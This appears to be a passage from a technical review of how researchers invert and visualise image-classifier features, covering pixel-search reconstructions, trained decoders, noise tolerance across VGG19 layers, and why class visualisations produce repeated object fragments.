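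The random starts were meant to rule out failed searches, and for most layers they do. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 starts for each of 24 photographs and found that the error had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest smoothness penalty, where it varied more. They used that penalty for the final pooling layer and all the fully connected layers, where the reconstructions lose coherence, so some of those runs may have got stuck at worse solutions than others.

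For these layers they fall back on checking whether AlexNet gives the reconstruction the same label as the original. With a suitable penalty, it did so for more than 80% of the images in most cases. The reconstructions therefore usually keep enough information for AlexNet to classify them, but a matching label doesn't show that the parts are assembled correctly, since an image of three flamingos and a detached head can be labelled "flamingo" as easily as an image of one whole bird.

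The penalty may also favour the wrong picture. The original photograph has a mismatch of zero, but its feathers and background are full of fine detail, which a weight of 50 penalises heavily. A smooth picture of several vague flamingos could therefore have a lower total. Mahendran and Vedaldi don't report the total for the originals, so, as with Kato and Harada's layouts, we can't tell whether the search failed to find the picture with the lowest total or whether that picture was itself wrong. Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained decoder later recovered colours and rough positions from the same fully connected layers, so at least some of the missing arrangement was in the code.

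### Better matches that look like nothing

Lowering the weight on the smoothness penalty from 50 to 0.5 brings the reconstruction's last-layer features closer to the photograph's, cutting the error from 8.5% to 5.3%, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report that the result barely resembles a natural image. Feature matching therefore doesn't select for natural-looking images, just as it doesn't select for the right layout. The scattered flamingos in the smoother reconstruction are visible only because of the penalty.

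People find the penalised pictures easier to understand. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions of the same photograph, made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and asked which picture's content was easier to understand. Some penalty was always better than none, and for very deep layers the strong one was clearly best.

Varying the penalty can also show whether a property of the reconstruction comes from the network or the penalty. Many of the deep reconstructions had large green areas. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the penalty, the green remained while random fine detail replaced the rest. Green also appeared in reconstructions of ten other photographs that contained none, and in reconstructions from a network trained on scenes instead of objects. The smoothness penalty treats all colours alike, so Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the green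 to the networks. The same check doesn't work for the arrangement of the flamingos, because none are recognisable when the penalty is weak.

Where the features allowed more than one position, the initial noise determined which one appeared. The penalty didn't, since it is the same whether a smooth flamingo is on the left or the right of a plain background.

### Pixel search since 2015

Researchers still use the method with small changes. In the extended paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi added jitter, a small random shift of the image before each step, which they took from Google's "inceptionism" work. Deep networks skip many positions in their early layers, and shifting the image changes which pixels are skipped, which gives crisper results. *Hypersolid* (2026), a paper on learning visual features, uses shifts of up to 32 pixels and a total variation penalty. It also starts with a 28×28 image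 and enlarges it in stages to 224×224. Starting small should help with arrangement, because the search has to settle the large shapes before it can add detail, but the paper uses the procedure to visualise features and does not test this.

Optimising pixels requires the network's weights and a new optimisation for each image. Perera and colleagues write that inversion research has largely turned to privacy, where an attacker may not have the weights, and that many newer methods train a decoder instead. Optimisation is still useful for studying what a code retains, because the network under study is the only learned component.

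### Recovering images from noisy features

In *Readout Representation* (2025), Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani asked how far an image's features can be moved from their original values while still allowing the image to be recovered. They computed the features of 64 ImageNet photographs in several networks, added random noise and inverted the noisy features.

They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original features and the noisy ones. To reach a distance c, the noise needs a variance of about

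Var(h) × (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

where Var(h) is the variance of the features themselves. For c = 0.7 this is 10.1, so the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, and the noisy features have a correlation of only 0.3 with the original ones. They used ten levels, from 0.1 to 0.99.

Deep Image Prior replaced total variation with an untrained network that turns a fixed random input into an image. The search adjusts this network's weights instead of the pixels. The network's structure favours smooth, natural-looking pictures, but without training on photographs it contains no information about where a bird's beak belongs.

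In the lower layers of VGG19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers, images reconstructed from features at a distance of 0.7 were still within 0.1 of the original, a pixel correlation of at least 0.9. Moving the parts around would lower that correlation, so it measures placement as well as content. Kato and Harada's reconstructions from bags of words reached about 0.5. VGG19's middle layers did nearly as well as the lower ones. The finding also held when Onoo and colleagues optimised the pixels directly, without Deep Image Prior.

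The likely reason is redundancy. VGG19's first layer computes about 3.2 million numbers from an image of about 150,000 pixel values. The noise changes each of those numbers independently, and no image could produce most of the resulting pattern of errors, so the closest match is an image in which the errors largely average out. Onoo and colleagues illustrate this with 100 simulated neurons that all respond to the same quantity. Even when noise disturbs every neuron, the quantity is easy to read from the group.

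The margin shrinks with depth. For each layer they calculated the largest distance at which they could still recover the image:

| Where the noise was added | Largest recoverable distance |
|---|---|
| Pixels, with no classifier | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first layer of block 1 | 0.81 |
| VGG19, first layer of block 2 | 0.78 |
| VGG19, first layer of block 3 | 0.73 |
| VGG19, first layer of block 4 | 0.40 |
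| VGG19, first layer of block 5 | 0.11 |

The first row is a control, which shows that Deep Image Prior removes some noise by itself, but not enough to explain the results for the early layers. The figure for block 5 varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so some of them had almost no margin.

These experiments strengthen the finding that convolutional layers keep the arrangement, since the early layers contain far more information about it than a reconstruction needs. They don't cover VGG19's fully connected layers, where one would expect extra flamingos to appear in the reconstruction. The trend is still relevant to those layers, because if a small disturbance to a deep code is enough to spoil the picture, a small remaining mismatch, like the ones Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted, could lose the arrangement.

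The method worked less evenly on transformers. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, behaved much like VGG19's. The lower layers of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, also tolerated much noise on average, but the reconstructions were unstable, and many were a single flat colour. A flat colour is unlikely to have the same features as a photograph, so these look like failures of the search more than a lack of information in CLIP.

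### Using the original image to invert its own features

Shu (*From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, 2026) objects to the whole approach because the resulting image depends on the starting noise and the prior. Shu tested this with ResNet18, another image classifier, on 16 photographs with three random starts each. After 2,000 steps, the features of the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.958 to the target, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Pixel similarity was only 0.035 between the reconstructions and the originals, and 0.101 between reconstructions from different starts. A modest shift or change of colour can lower pixel similarity as much as jumbling the subject does, but these images clearly had little in common.

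Shu's alternative keeps the original photograph and uses it during the inversion. The method runs the photograph through the network and then works backwards from the chosen feature, one block of layers at a time:

1. Backpropagation sends the feature back through the block, using the block's derivatives at the original photograph. The result shows how strongly each earlier number affects the feature, but it isn't an estimate of what those numbers were.
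2. A fixed matrix converts this signal into such an estimate. Shu calculates the matrix once, by a form of linear regression on 4,096 training images.
3. The method sends the estimate forward through the same derivatives, compares the outcome with the values it started from, and sends the difference back. A second fitted matrix turns the difference into a correction.

Repeating this down to the pixels gives an image in a single pass. On the same 16 photographs, it took 0.139 seconds per image instead of 24.4, and the results had a pixel similarity of 0.939 to the originals.

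This apparently vast improvement may come partly from the derivatives, which carry information that the code doesn't. Backpropagation through max pooling sends the signal only to the position that had the largest response. In the toy network, the code (5, 5) fits 50 pictures. If we also know which position held each maximum, we can send one 5 back to the top left and the other to the bottom right, which puts the eye and the beak in the right places. The code doesn't specify those places, since the same (5, 5) would give the swapped picture if we used that picture's positions instead.

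Shu ran essentially this test on real photographs. Combining the features of photograph A with the derivatives from photograph B gave an image with a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. The features have some influence, since setting them to zero gives a blank output and selecting different channels gives different images. But for ResNet18, the overall image resembles the photograph that supplied the derivatives.

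Shu acknowledges that the two methods use different information and that the aim is not to reconstruct the input from a compressed code. The method addresses what a particular feature picks out in a particular photograph, so it makes sense to use the photograph. It can't measure how much a code retains, because inverting the code this way requires already having the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi made the same distinction in 2014 between their work and the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, an earlier visualisation method that also passes back the positions of the maxima from max pooling.

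The dependence on the starting noise, which Shu objects to, is useful evidence about what a code retains. If two images match the code equally well but have the beak on different sides, the code doesn't determine the side. However, neither Shu's searches nor Mahendran and Vedaldi's reached an exact match, and the side of the beak may be encoded in the part they failed to match.

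## Inverting AlexNet with a trained decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct photographs from the same AlexNet layers that Mahendran and Vedaldi had inverted by searching for pixels. The reconstructions were blurry, but large objects appeared roughly where they belonged, even when the decoder received only the last layer's 1,000 numbers. The deep layers therefore seem to keep some of the spatial arrangement that the pixel search failed to recover, unless the decoder filled it in from patterns it learned in training.

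### Why the decoder returns an average

During training, the decoder receives the code of a photograph and outputs an image, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between that image and the photograph. Take all the natural images with a given code and look at one pixel. If its average brightness in those images is m and the decoder outputs a, the expected squared error is

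variance of the pixel + (a − m)²

The variance depends only on the images, so the best output is a = m. Doing this at every pixel gives the expected pre-image, which is the average of all natural images with that code, weighted by how common each one is.

Suppose we know from a code that a picture contains one white spot (brightness 1) on a black background (brightness 0), and that the spot is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

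| Decoder's output | Left | Right | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spot, always on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No spot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two half-strength ghosts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two faint spots halve the error, although no photograph contains them. If the spot were on the left four times out of five, the best output would be 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right, with an error of 0.32. If the code determined which side the spot was on, the best output would be one bright spot, with no error. This is why Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the amount of blur as a measure of how much the code leaves undetermined.

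*Learning in an Uncertain World* (2016) points out that an average can be a poor answer when the possible answers form two separate clusters, because it falls between them, where hardly any answers lie. A network trained to output the spot's coordinates would put the spot midway between its two possible places, where it never is, while a network that outputs pixels would at least show both places.

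Real decoders only approximate the expected pre-image. Two photographs are very unlikely to share the same 4,096 numbers, so a decoder averages photographs whose codes it can't tell apart. A better decoder might distinguish more of them and produce a sharper picture from the same code, so the blur can make the code seem to have lost more information than it has.

### The decoder

For codes without a grid, the decoder starts with three fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. It reshapes the last layer's output into a 4×4 grid with 256 channels, which five up-convolutional layers enlarge to a 128×128 colour image. An up-convolutional layer puts each value in the corner of a 2×2 block of zeros, doubling the grid's width and height, and then applies an ordinary convolution to fill the gaps. The fully connected layers have separate weights for every cell of the 4×4 grid, so the decoder can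 learn to associate a certain mixture of numbers with a bird on the left. Decoders for codes that still have a grid use only convolutions and up-convolutions.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer on the ImageNet training photographs. Once trained, a decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the pixel search. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) attribute the method's limited use on later networks to the resources needed for training. For a network with eight equally large stages, separate decoders would need 4.5 times as many weights as the network itself. Rathjens and colleagues instead train one small inverse per stage and chain the inverses together, which takes only as many weights as the network has.

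### Joining 3,000 SIFT patches

Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted hand-designed features. In their example photograph, SIFT picks out about 3,000 patches and describes each one relative to its own size and orientation. They divide the image into cells of 4×4 pixels and give each cell 133 numbers: the patch's 128-number descriptor, its exact position within the cell, the sine and cosine of its angle, and the logarithm of its scale. Cells without a patch contain zeros. In the rare cases where several patches share a cell, they keep one at random.

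To make a picture from this, the decoder has to rotate each patch back, stretch or shrink it, and blend it with its neighbours. It learned these steps from examples. The reconstruction looks natural and only a little blurry.

The decoder assembles the image successfully here, from many more pieces than the 169 in Kato and Harada's bags of words. But the patches came with their positions, so the decoder had to join them but didn't have to work out where they went.

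Over the whole test set, the SIFT decoder had a pixel error of 28%, where 100% is the average distance between two test photographs. The HOG decoder did slightly better, at 24%, while the pixel search and HOGgles had errors of 63% and 61% on HOG. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that their advantage is unsurprising, because only their method trains directly on pixel error. They also inverted local binary patterns, which record whether each of a pixel's eight neighbours is brighter than it is, with an error of 38%. The pixel search can't invert these because they have no usable gradient, but a decoder can be trained using only pairs of codes and photographs.

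### What the decoder recovers from AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox use conv5 to mean the fifth convolution together with its pooling, and fc6, fc7 and fc8 to mean the three fully connected layers. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs, though deeper layers gave less fine detail. Quality dropped visibly between conv5 and fc6, where the features are no longer arranged in a grid. Reconstructions from all three fully connected layers still preserved colours and rough positions.

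Dosovitskiy and Brox put the error from fc6 at roughly twice the error from conv5. Their follow-up paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), lists 35% for conv5 and 51% for fc6, which is closer to one and a half times. The errors for fc7 and fc8 are 56% and 58%.

As a baseline, a decoder that ignored the code and always output the average photograph would have an error of about 71%, because the squared distance between two unrelated pictures is on average twice the squared distance from one picture to the average of them all. In squared error, the conv5 decoder removes roughly three quarters of that baseline's error, the fc6 decoder about half, and the fc8 decoder about a third. Dosovitskiy and Brox describe the fc8 error as fairly low, because the decoder gets the colours and the large objects right, but it is much closer to the baseline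 than to zero.

Dosovitskiy and Brox then tested whether the fully connected layers were too small to hold more of the image. They used AlexNet as the encoder in an autoencoder, where an encoder and a decoder train together to reproduce their input. AlexNet's layers kept their sizes, but its weights could now change during training. The reconstructions from conv5 became almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers were still blurred, but far less than before. So 4,096 numbers can hold much more of an image than they do in the original AlexNet, and most of the loss at these layers comes from training the network to classify.

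One autoencoder result confirms that the reconstruction error depends partly on the decoder. The best reconstructions came from the fourth convolutional layer, while the error from the first was quite high. A later layer can't contain information about the image that is missing from the earlier layers feeding it, so the information in the code can't explain the difference. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the deeper autoencoders learned a better image prior.

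#### The coloured apple

A decoder could get many colours right by guessing, as the ones for HOG and SIFT did. To test whether fc8 contains colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple and changed its hue to green and to blue. AlexNet labelled the red apple a pomegranate (with 93% confidence), the green one a Granny Smith (99%) and the blue one a croquet ball (96%). The decoder recovered the colour precisely from the fc8 scores. Blue apples are rare enough that the decoder could hardly have guessed the colour, so it must have come from the scores.

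Removing the five highest scores made little difference to the reconstruction, so the decoder relied mainly on the small probabilities that AlexNet gave to the other 995 classes. It could therefore reconstruct an image well even when AlexNet misclassified it.

The evidence for position is less detailed. The appendix to the 2016 paper illustrates that the deep layers preserve an object's position as well as its colour, but neither paper measures how far objects move or whether parts stay attached to the right object.

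### Which units are active

The fc6 code retains information about position even though it has no spatial grid, and an experiment by Dosovitskiy and Brox suggests how. They replaced every non-zero number in the code with the same fixed value, chosen to keep the code's overall length the same. Because the fc6 and fc7 codes contain no negative numbers, this left only a record of which units were active. The reconstruction from fc6 hardly changed, so nearly all the information that the decoder used was in which units were active, not how strongly they responded.

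Setting a random half of the numbers to zero did more damage, even though AlexNet was trained with this disturbance, called dropout, in those layers. Removing the weakest half of the active units and binarising the rest did little harm, so the strength of a unit's response seems to indicate how much the unit matters to the picture. Such changes ruined the autoencoders' codes, and Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that the binary code appears only when a network is trained to classify, with dropout.

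*Readout Representation* did not test noise in VGG19's fully connected layers, and in the convolutional layers the tolerance to noise shrank with depth. Binarisation is gentler in one respect, because it keeps the pattern of active units, but it shows that a fully connected code can change considerably and still retain the rough picture. A small remaining mismatch in the code is therefore less likely to be the only reason the pixel search misplaced its flamingos.

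### Mixed and random codes

Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave their decoders codes that no photograph had produced. When they mixed the conv5 codes of two photographs, the decoder overlaid one picture on the other, whereas mixing the fc6 codes made one picture morph smoothly into the other.

The overlay makes sense because conv5 codes are arranged in a grid. Averaging two codes leaves each part in its own cell at half strength, so both pictures remain in place. The morphing is harder to interpret. It may reflect how fc6 represents images, but it may also come from the fc6 decoder, which starts with three fully connected layers that the conv5 decoder lacks. These layers can combine the whole code into one picture.

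Dosovitskiy and Brox made the random codes by drawing each number separately from the values that the feature takes across 4,096 photographs. This keeps every feature's usual range but destroys the relationships between features. The images decoded from random conv5 codes looked like abstract art. Those from the fully connected layers looked much more like real scenes, although the codes were just as random. Some of their coherence must therefore come from the decoder, and Dosovitskiy and Brox take the result as evidence that it has learned an image prior.

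### Why the two methods disagree about position

Dosovitskiy and Brox write that colour and position are completely lost when the pixel search inverts the deeper layers, whereas their decoder recovers both. But the pixel search optimises an image to match the code. The decoder is instead trained to reproduce the photograph, without any measure of whether its output has the same code.

The error figures in the two original papers are therefore not comparable. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 8.5% for the last layer is a distance between codes, while the decoder's 58% is a distance between pictures. The 2016 paper measures both for several methods:

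| Method | Error in | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | pixels | 71% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Pixel search | features | 19% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| 2015 decoder | pixels | 35% | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| 2016 decoder | pixels | 43% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| 2016 decoder | features | 37% | 48% | 45% | 29% |

The pixel search finds an image whose features closely match the original's, even though its pixels do not. Feature errors for the 2015 decoder are not available, but a newer decoder trained only on pixel error had a feature error of 79% at fc6. In AlexNet's fc6 features, the decoder's blurred picture was almost as different from the original as an unrelated photograph would be.

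The pixel search has a larger pixel error from every fully connected layer than the average photograph's 71%, although its pictures plainly contain parts of the right object. Pixel error penalizes sharp detail in the wrong place more than no detail at all. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of a zebra pattern, for which a plain grey image has half the error of the same pattern shifted by one stripe width. Rathjens and colleagues saw the same effect with their chained inverses, which are trained to match intermediate codes. Their reconstructions from the late stages of an object detector had a higher error than the average image but still showed the objects.

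The methods also differ in their priors. The pixel search only favors smooth images, but the decoder has learned from the ImageNet photographs what pictures usually contain. For example, a code might be a single number, the total response to birds on the left minus the total for birds on the right. One bird on the left gives 5. Two birds on the left and one on the right also give 10 − 5 = 5, so a pixel search could return either picture. If nearly all the training photographs with birds show just one, a decoder will put one bird on the left, taking the side from the code and the number of birds from what it learned in training.

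Something like this probably happens in AlexNet, which would make both results right. The deep code narrows down where the object is if the image is known to be an ordinary photograph, but not if it could be any possible image, including one with scattered flamingos.

### Removing the blur

In the 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox set out to get sharp pictures by training the decoder on a weighted sum of three losses:

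L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img

L_img is the old squared pixel error. L_feat is the squared difference between the features of the output and those of the photograph, usually AlexNet's conv5 features. Moving a feather by a few pixels barely changes these features, but replacing the feathers with a smooth smear changes them more, so L_feat, unlike L_img, does not reward averaging fine detail.

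The adversarial loss, L_adv, comes from a third network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the decoder to distinguish the decoder's outputs from real photographs. If the discriminator gives an output a probability p of being real, L_adv is −ln p. The loss is 4.6 for an obvious fake with p = 0.01 and 0.7 for an output rated equally likely to be real or fake, with p = 0.5.

Training the fc6 decoder without some of its losses showed what each contributes. With only the pixel loss, the pictures were blurred as before. With the pixel and adversarial losses, they were sharp but showed objects that weren't in the photograph, because any realistic picture that roughly fits the blur can satisfy both losses. Without the adversarial loss, they were very noisy. Without the pixel loss, the method still worked well, apart from artefacts at the borders and less stable training.

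The discriminator does little to enforce the arrangement of parts. Dosovitskiy and Brox designed it to check local statistics, so after five convolutional layers it averages each channel over the whole image. In the version for ImageNet pictures, each response before the averaging depends on a patch 63 pixels wide, about a quarter of the image's width. A picture with a realistic beak and a realistic eye could pass even if the two were swapped. The discriminator also receives the AlexNet code, which may help it reject objects of the wrong kind. But the pressure to put large parts in the right places has to come mainly from the conv5 features, which still have a 6×6 grid, and from the pixel loss.

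With all three losses, the reconstructions from conv5 were nearly perfect. Those from the fully connected layers kept the colours and the positions of large objects, and some simple objects and landscapes came out almost perfectly even from fc8. Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed reconstructions back into AlexNet and decoded the resulting codes, repeating this up to 20 times. With all three losses, the picture changed very little over several rounds, whereas with the pixel loss alone it quickly diverged from the original. Later researchers used these decoders as generators for activation maximisation.

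### What a sharp picture conceals

Making the images sharper raised the pixel error, which at fc6 went from 46% with the pixel loss alone to 55% with all three losses. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that some increase in error is unavoidable when the original can't be recovered exactly. Near the limit of what is possible, a method can't become more realistic without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less realistic. In the example with the white spot, a realistic picture has to contain one bright spot, so the decoder must choose which side to put it on. Its average squared error is then 1, twice that of the ghosts. Blau and Michaeli show that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. The rise from 46% to 55% is about a 1.4-fold increase in squared error.

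The ghosts also showed that the code didn't specify which side the spot was on. When a sharp decoder shows one spot on the left, a viewer can't tell whether the code specified that position or the decoder supplied it.

Generating several images from the same code would reveal the uncertainty again. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered adding random noise to the decoder's input, but expected the noise to have no effect, because each code in the training data comes with only one photograph and the loss does not encourage variety. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, later generated multiple images per code with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, guided here by the code. They infer that the code contains whatever stays the same across the samples and has lost whatever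 varies greatly. The second inference is safer than the first. If every sample shows a bird with its beak below its eyes, the code may have fixed this, or the diffusion model may simply have learned that birds look that way.

Sampling can also recover information that blur hides. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits that had been randomly shifted, rotated and stretched on a 40×40 canvas. One classifier max-pooled each channel over the whole canvas before its fully connected layer, as in the toy network with the eye and the beak. A decoder trained on squared error produced little more than a smear from that layer. Nash and colleagues also trained a model that generates images by sampling one pixel at a time. Its samples showed clear digits with the right style and rotation,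 but in varying places. The layer had kept the digit's shape but lost its position, so the squared-error decoder blurred the shape by averaging over possible positions.

They estimate that the pooling discarded about 4.5 nats of information, enough to single out one of about 90 equally likely positions. The same classifier without the pooling kept the digit's location through its fully connected layer, and so did a classifier made entirely of fully connected layers.

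## Images synthesised for one class: many heads and no bodies

Activation maximisation has no original photograph to match. When researchers apply it to a classifier's output for "ostrich", they often get several ostrich heads without bodies. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) gave the clearest early explanation of this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* and tried two remedies. They also concluded from the improved pictures that classifiers learn how whole objects are put together, but that is harder to establish.

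### From single filters to ImageNet classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. For a unit with response h(x), they looked for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

which is the image with the strongest response among all images of the same length ρ. The limit is necessary because a first-layer unit's response grows in proportion to the pixel values, so without it the response could grow forever. After each uphill step, the search rescaled the image to length ρ.

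Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit in networks trained on 28×28 handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. On 20×20 patches, the starts no longer led to the same pattern, and the team doubted that a high-level unit would still have one simple picture as images got larger.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to an ImageNet classifier. They maximised

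S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the score of class c for image I, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. They avoided the probability because it can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The images contained recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but the ears appeared all over the picture.

Google engineers made such images famous two years later. In *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), they turned noise into images of bananas by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells included arms, perhaps because the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. They also started from photographs and strengthened whatever a chosen layer detected. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more like one, which made the layer respond more strongly on the next pass,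 until a detailed bird appeared.

### Why the heads multiply

The same feedback operates everywhere in the image at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a gradient step for "ostrich" both intensifies the ostriches already present and draws new fragments of ostrich elsewhere. The gradient is a single list of pixel changes that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so the search can't apply only the first.

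The usual penalty on pixel values can make this worse. Suppose an image has room for four separate heads, the class score adds up their contrasts, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared contrasts. The best contrast for each head is then 5, which adds 5 to the score and 2.5 to the penalty.

| Picture | Score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head at contrast 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
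| One head at contrast 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Four heads at contrast 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Four moderate heads score higher than one vivid head because the penalty grows with the square of the contrast. Fixing the length of the image vector, as Erhan does, has the same effect, since spreading the contrast over four heads instead of one doubles the summed response. Heads can multiply as long as the class score behaves roughly like a sum over positions, even though a real score isn't a plain sum.

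The second cause is that a single class covers several types of image. A bell pepper can be red, green or yellow, whole or cut open, alone or in a pile. Nguyen and colleagues call each type a facet, and a unit that responds to several types multifaceted. The objective does not specify which facet to draw, so one region of the image may develop towards a close-up of a green pepper and another towards a heap of red ones. This would explain mismatched colours and scales, which the first cause alone would not.

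Different random starts don't help much if they all lead to a similar mixture. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) had already separated some facets by switching off random halves of the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 during the search. Different halves gave different poses, species, scales and layouts for the same class, and the choice of half mattered more than the starting noise. With all the connections on, the image combined parts in different styles. But Nguyen and colleagues note that this method had shown only two facets per unit, and they wanted to find facets systematically.

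### Starting from an average photograph

Their algorithm changes the starting image but keeps the same objective. They used CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, and took the roughly 1,300 training photographs for each class.

1. Compute the fc7 code of every photograph.
2. Reduce each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
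3. Place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar codes close together.
4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.
5. For each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre.
6. Run activation maximisation from that average instead of from noise.

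The priors in the last step are total variation and jitter, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's later work. After each uphill step, a separate procedure smooths the image. The number 15 came from trial and error, as averages of 1, 50, 100 or 200 photographs worked less well. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so getting ten pictures doesn't mean the unit has ten facets.

The network's codes determine which photographs are grouped together, but the average is taken over the photographs' pixels, so it includes information from them about where the sky, the ground and the object usually are.

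### Drawing in the centre

Average images address the mixing of facets. Nguyen and colleagues introduced centre-biased regularisation to address the repeated fragments. They had noticed that very strong smoothing tends to produce one blurred object in the middle of the picture, so they started with that object and sharpened it without letting new ones form.

The first three phases last 150 steps each. Across them, the smoothing gets weaker, the step size falls from 11 to 6 to 1, and the canvas grows from 227 to 272 to 327 pixels across. The network still receives a 227-pixel window, whose centre must stay near the centre of the canvas. By the third phase, an exactly centred window leaves out a border 50 pixels wide, so the middle of the picture gets far more updates than the edges. Phase four runs for 30 steps and uses only the central 127×127 pixels of the gradient. In phase five, the window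 can move anywhere for 10 steps, to even out the sharpness.

For the class "milk can", this method produced one can where the earlier method had drawn many fragments. It doesn't guarantee a single object. When it does produce one, the method determines the object's position and creates much of the pressure to draw only one.

### What improved, and who judged it

Starting from average images gave recognisably different pictures for the same unit. The "movie theater" unit produced rows of seats and a stage, and also the building's front by day and by night. The "bow tie" unit produced ties on a white background, on one person, on two people and on cats. Some "grocery store" pictures showed rows of fruit so clearly that the network labelled them "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second.

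The colours also became more natural. In earlier work the background hardly changed from class to class, but now some pictures were clearly under water or beneath a blue sky. Nguyen and colleagues also found the objects more coherent, though some were still repeated. A typical photograph of a beacon shows one lighthouse, but their picture could still show several. This fits their diagnosis, since an average image can settle which facet to draw, but each gradient step still mixes strengthening existing objects with adding new ones.

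The evidence for all of this comes from looking at the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues call the comparison subjective and invite readers to judge for themselves. They took some precautions, such as comparing methods on classes that had appeared in earlier papers and always showing the largest cluster in that comparison. But they didn't count heads or ask independent viewers, as Kato and Harada had done for their reconstructions, and they picked many of the examples of different facets by hand. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns about two such habits in the field, cherry-picking and heavy dependence on the initial image.

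### Other routes to variety

*Feature Visualization* judged the average-image method to have had limited success. Olah and colleagues instead synthesise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a table

G_ij = Σ (response of channel i at a position) × (response of channel j at the same position)

summed over all positions in a layer. The diversity term then lowers the total when two images have similar tables. Like sum pooling, G ignores positions, so the term can push one image towards fur and another towards feathers but can't reward two images for arranging the same features differently.

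Generating diverse images can still correct a wrong reading of a unit. One unit's ordinary image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. But some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. However, pushing the images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, and doesn't necessarily separate the types a person would, such as footballs and golf balls.

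Some units respond to different ideas rather than different facets of one idea. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Nguyen and colleagues had already found a unit in fc6 whose picture combined a turtle with a scuba diver. Even when the search started from averages of human faces or cars, it produced something like a turtle in goggles. Mixing facets can't fully explain such a picture, because different starting images still led to similar results.

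Olah and colleagues conclude that single units may be the wrong thing to visualise, and treat any weighted combination of units as a possible target. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations were also often interpretable, but less often than single units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) explains a prediction by synthesising an image that maximises the summed response of the units that contributed to it.

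These combinations mostly concern appearance. When Olah and colleagues made a series of images that passed gradually from one unit to another, they added a term that encouraged similar responses in lower layers, and let the images share some of their parameters. Both additions helped the objects line up from one image to the next, so the alignment was partly a result of the method. The researchers also say they have almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations.

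### Halfway between two photographs

Nguyen and colleagues also tested starting images that contained two facets. They took two photographs of the same class from different clusters, made eight blends running from one to the other, and started a search from each blend and each original.

The search usually settled on one facet. For ostriches, it produced either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain, but no hybrids. It kept the starting image's type of scene but not its details. Even when it started from an unblended photograph, it completely replaced the main subject and produced more than one ostrich.

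Sometimes the method reproduced neither facet. Whether it started from a stuffed pepper, a cut-open one or a blend of the two, it produced what looked like a whole pepper with inconsistent colouring. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so common in the training set that most starting points lead to them. They also consider that the two facets may share too many details, such as shiny skin, for the starting image to keep the search near one facet.

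The ostrich result does not necessarily show that the network makes distant regions agree. Every region of a blend contains traces of both photographs, but each photograph has the same weight everywhere. If eight blends are evenly spaced, none is exactly half and half, so each region could come to resemble the stronger photograph without any influence from the others. A fairer test would use one photograph for the left half of the starting image and the other for the right.

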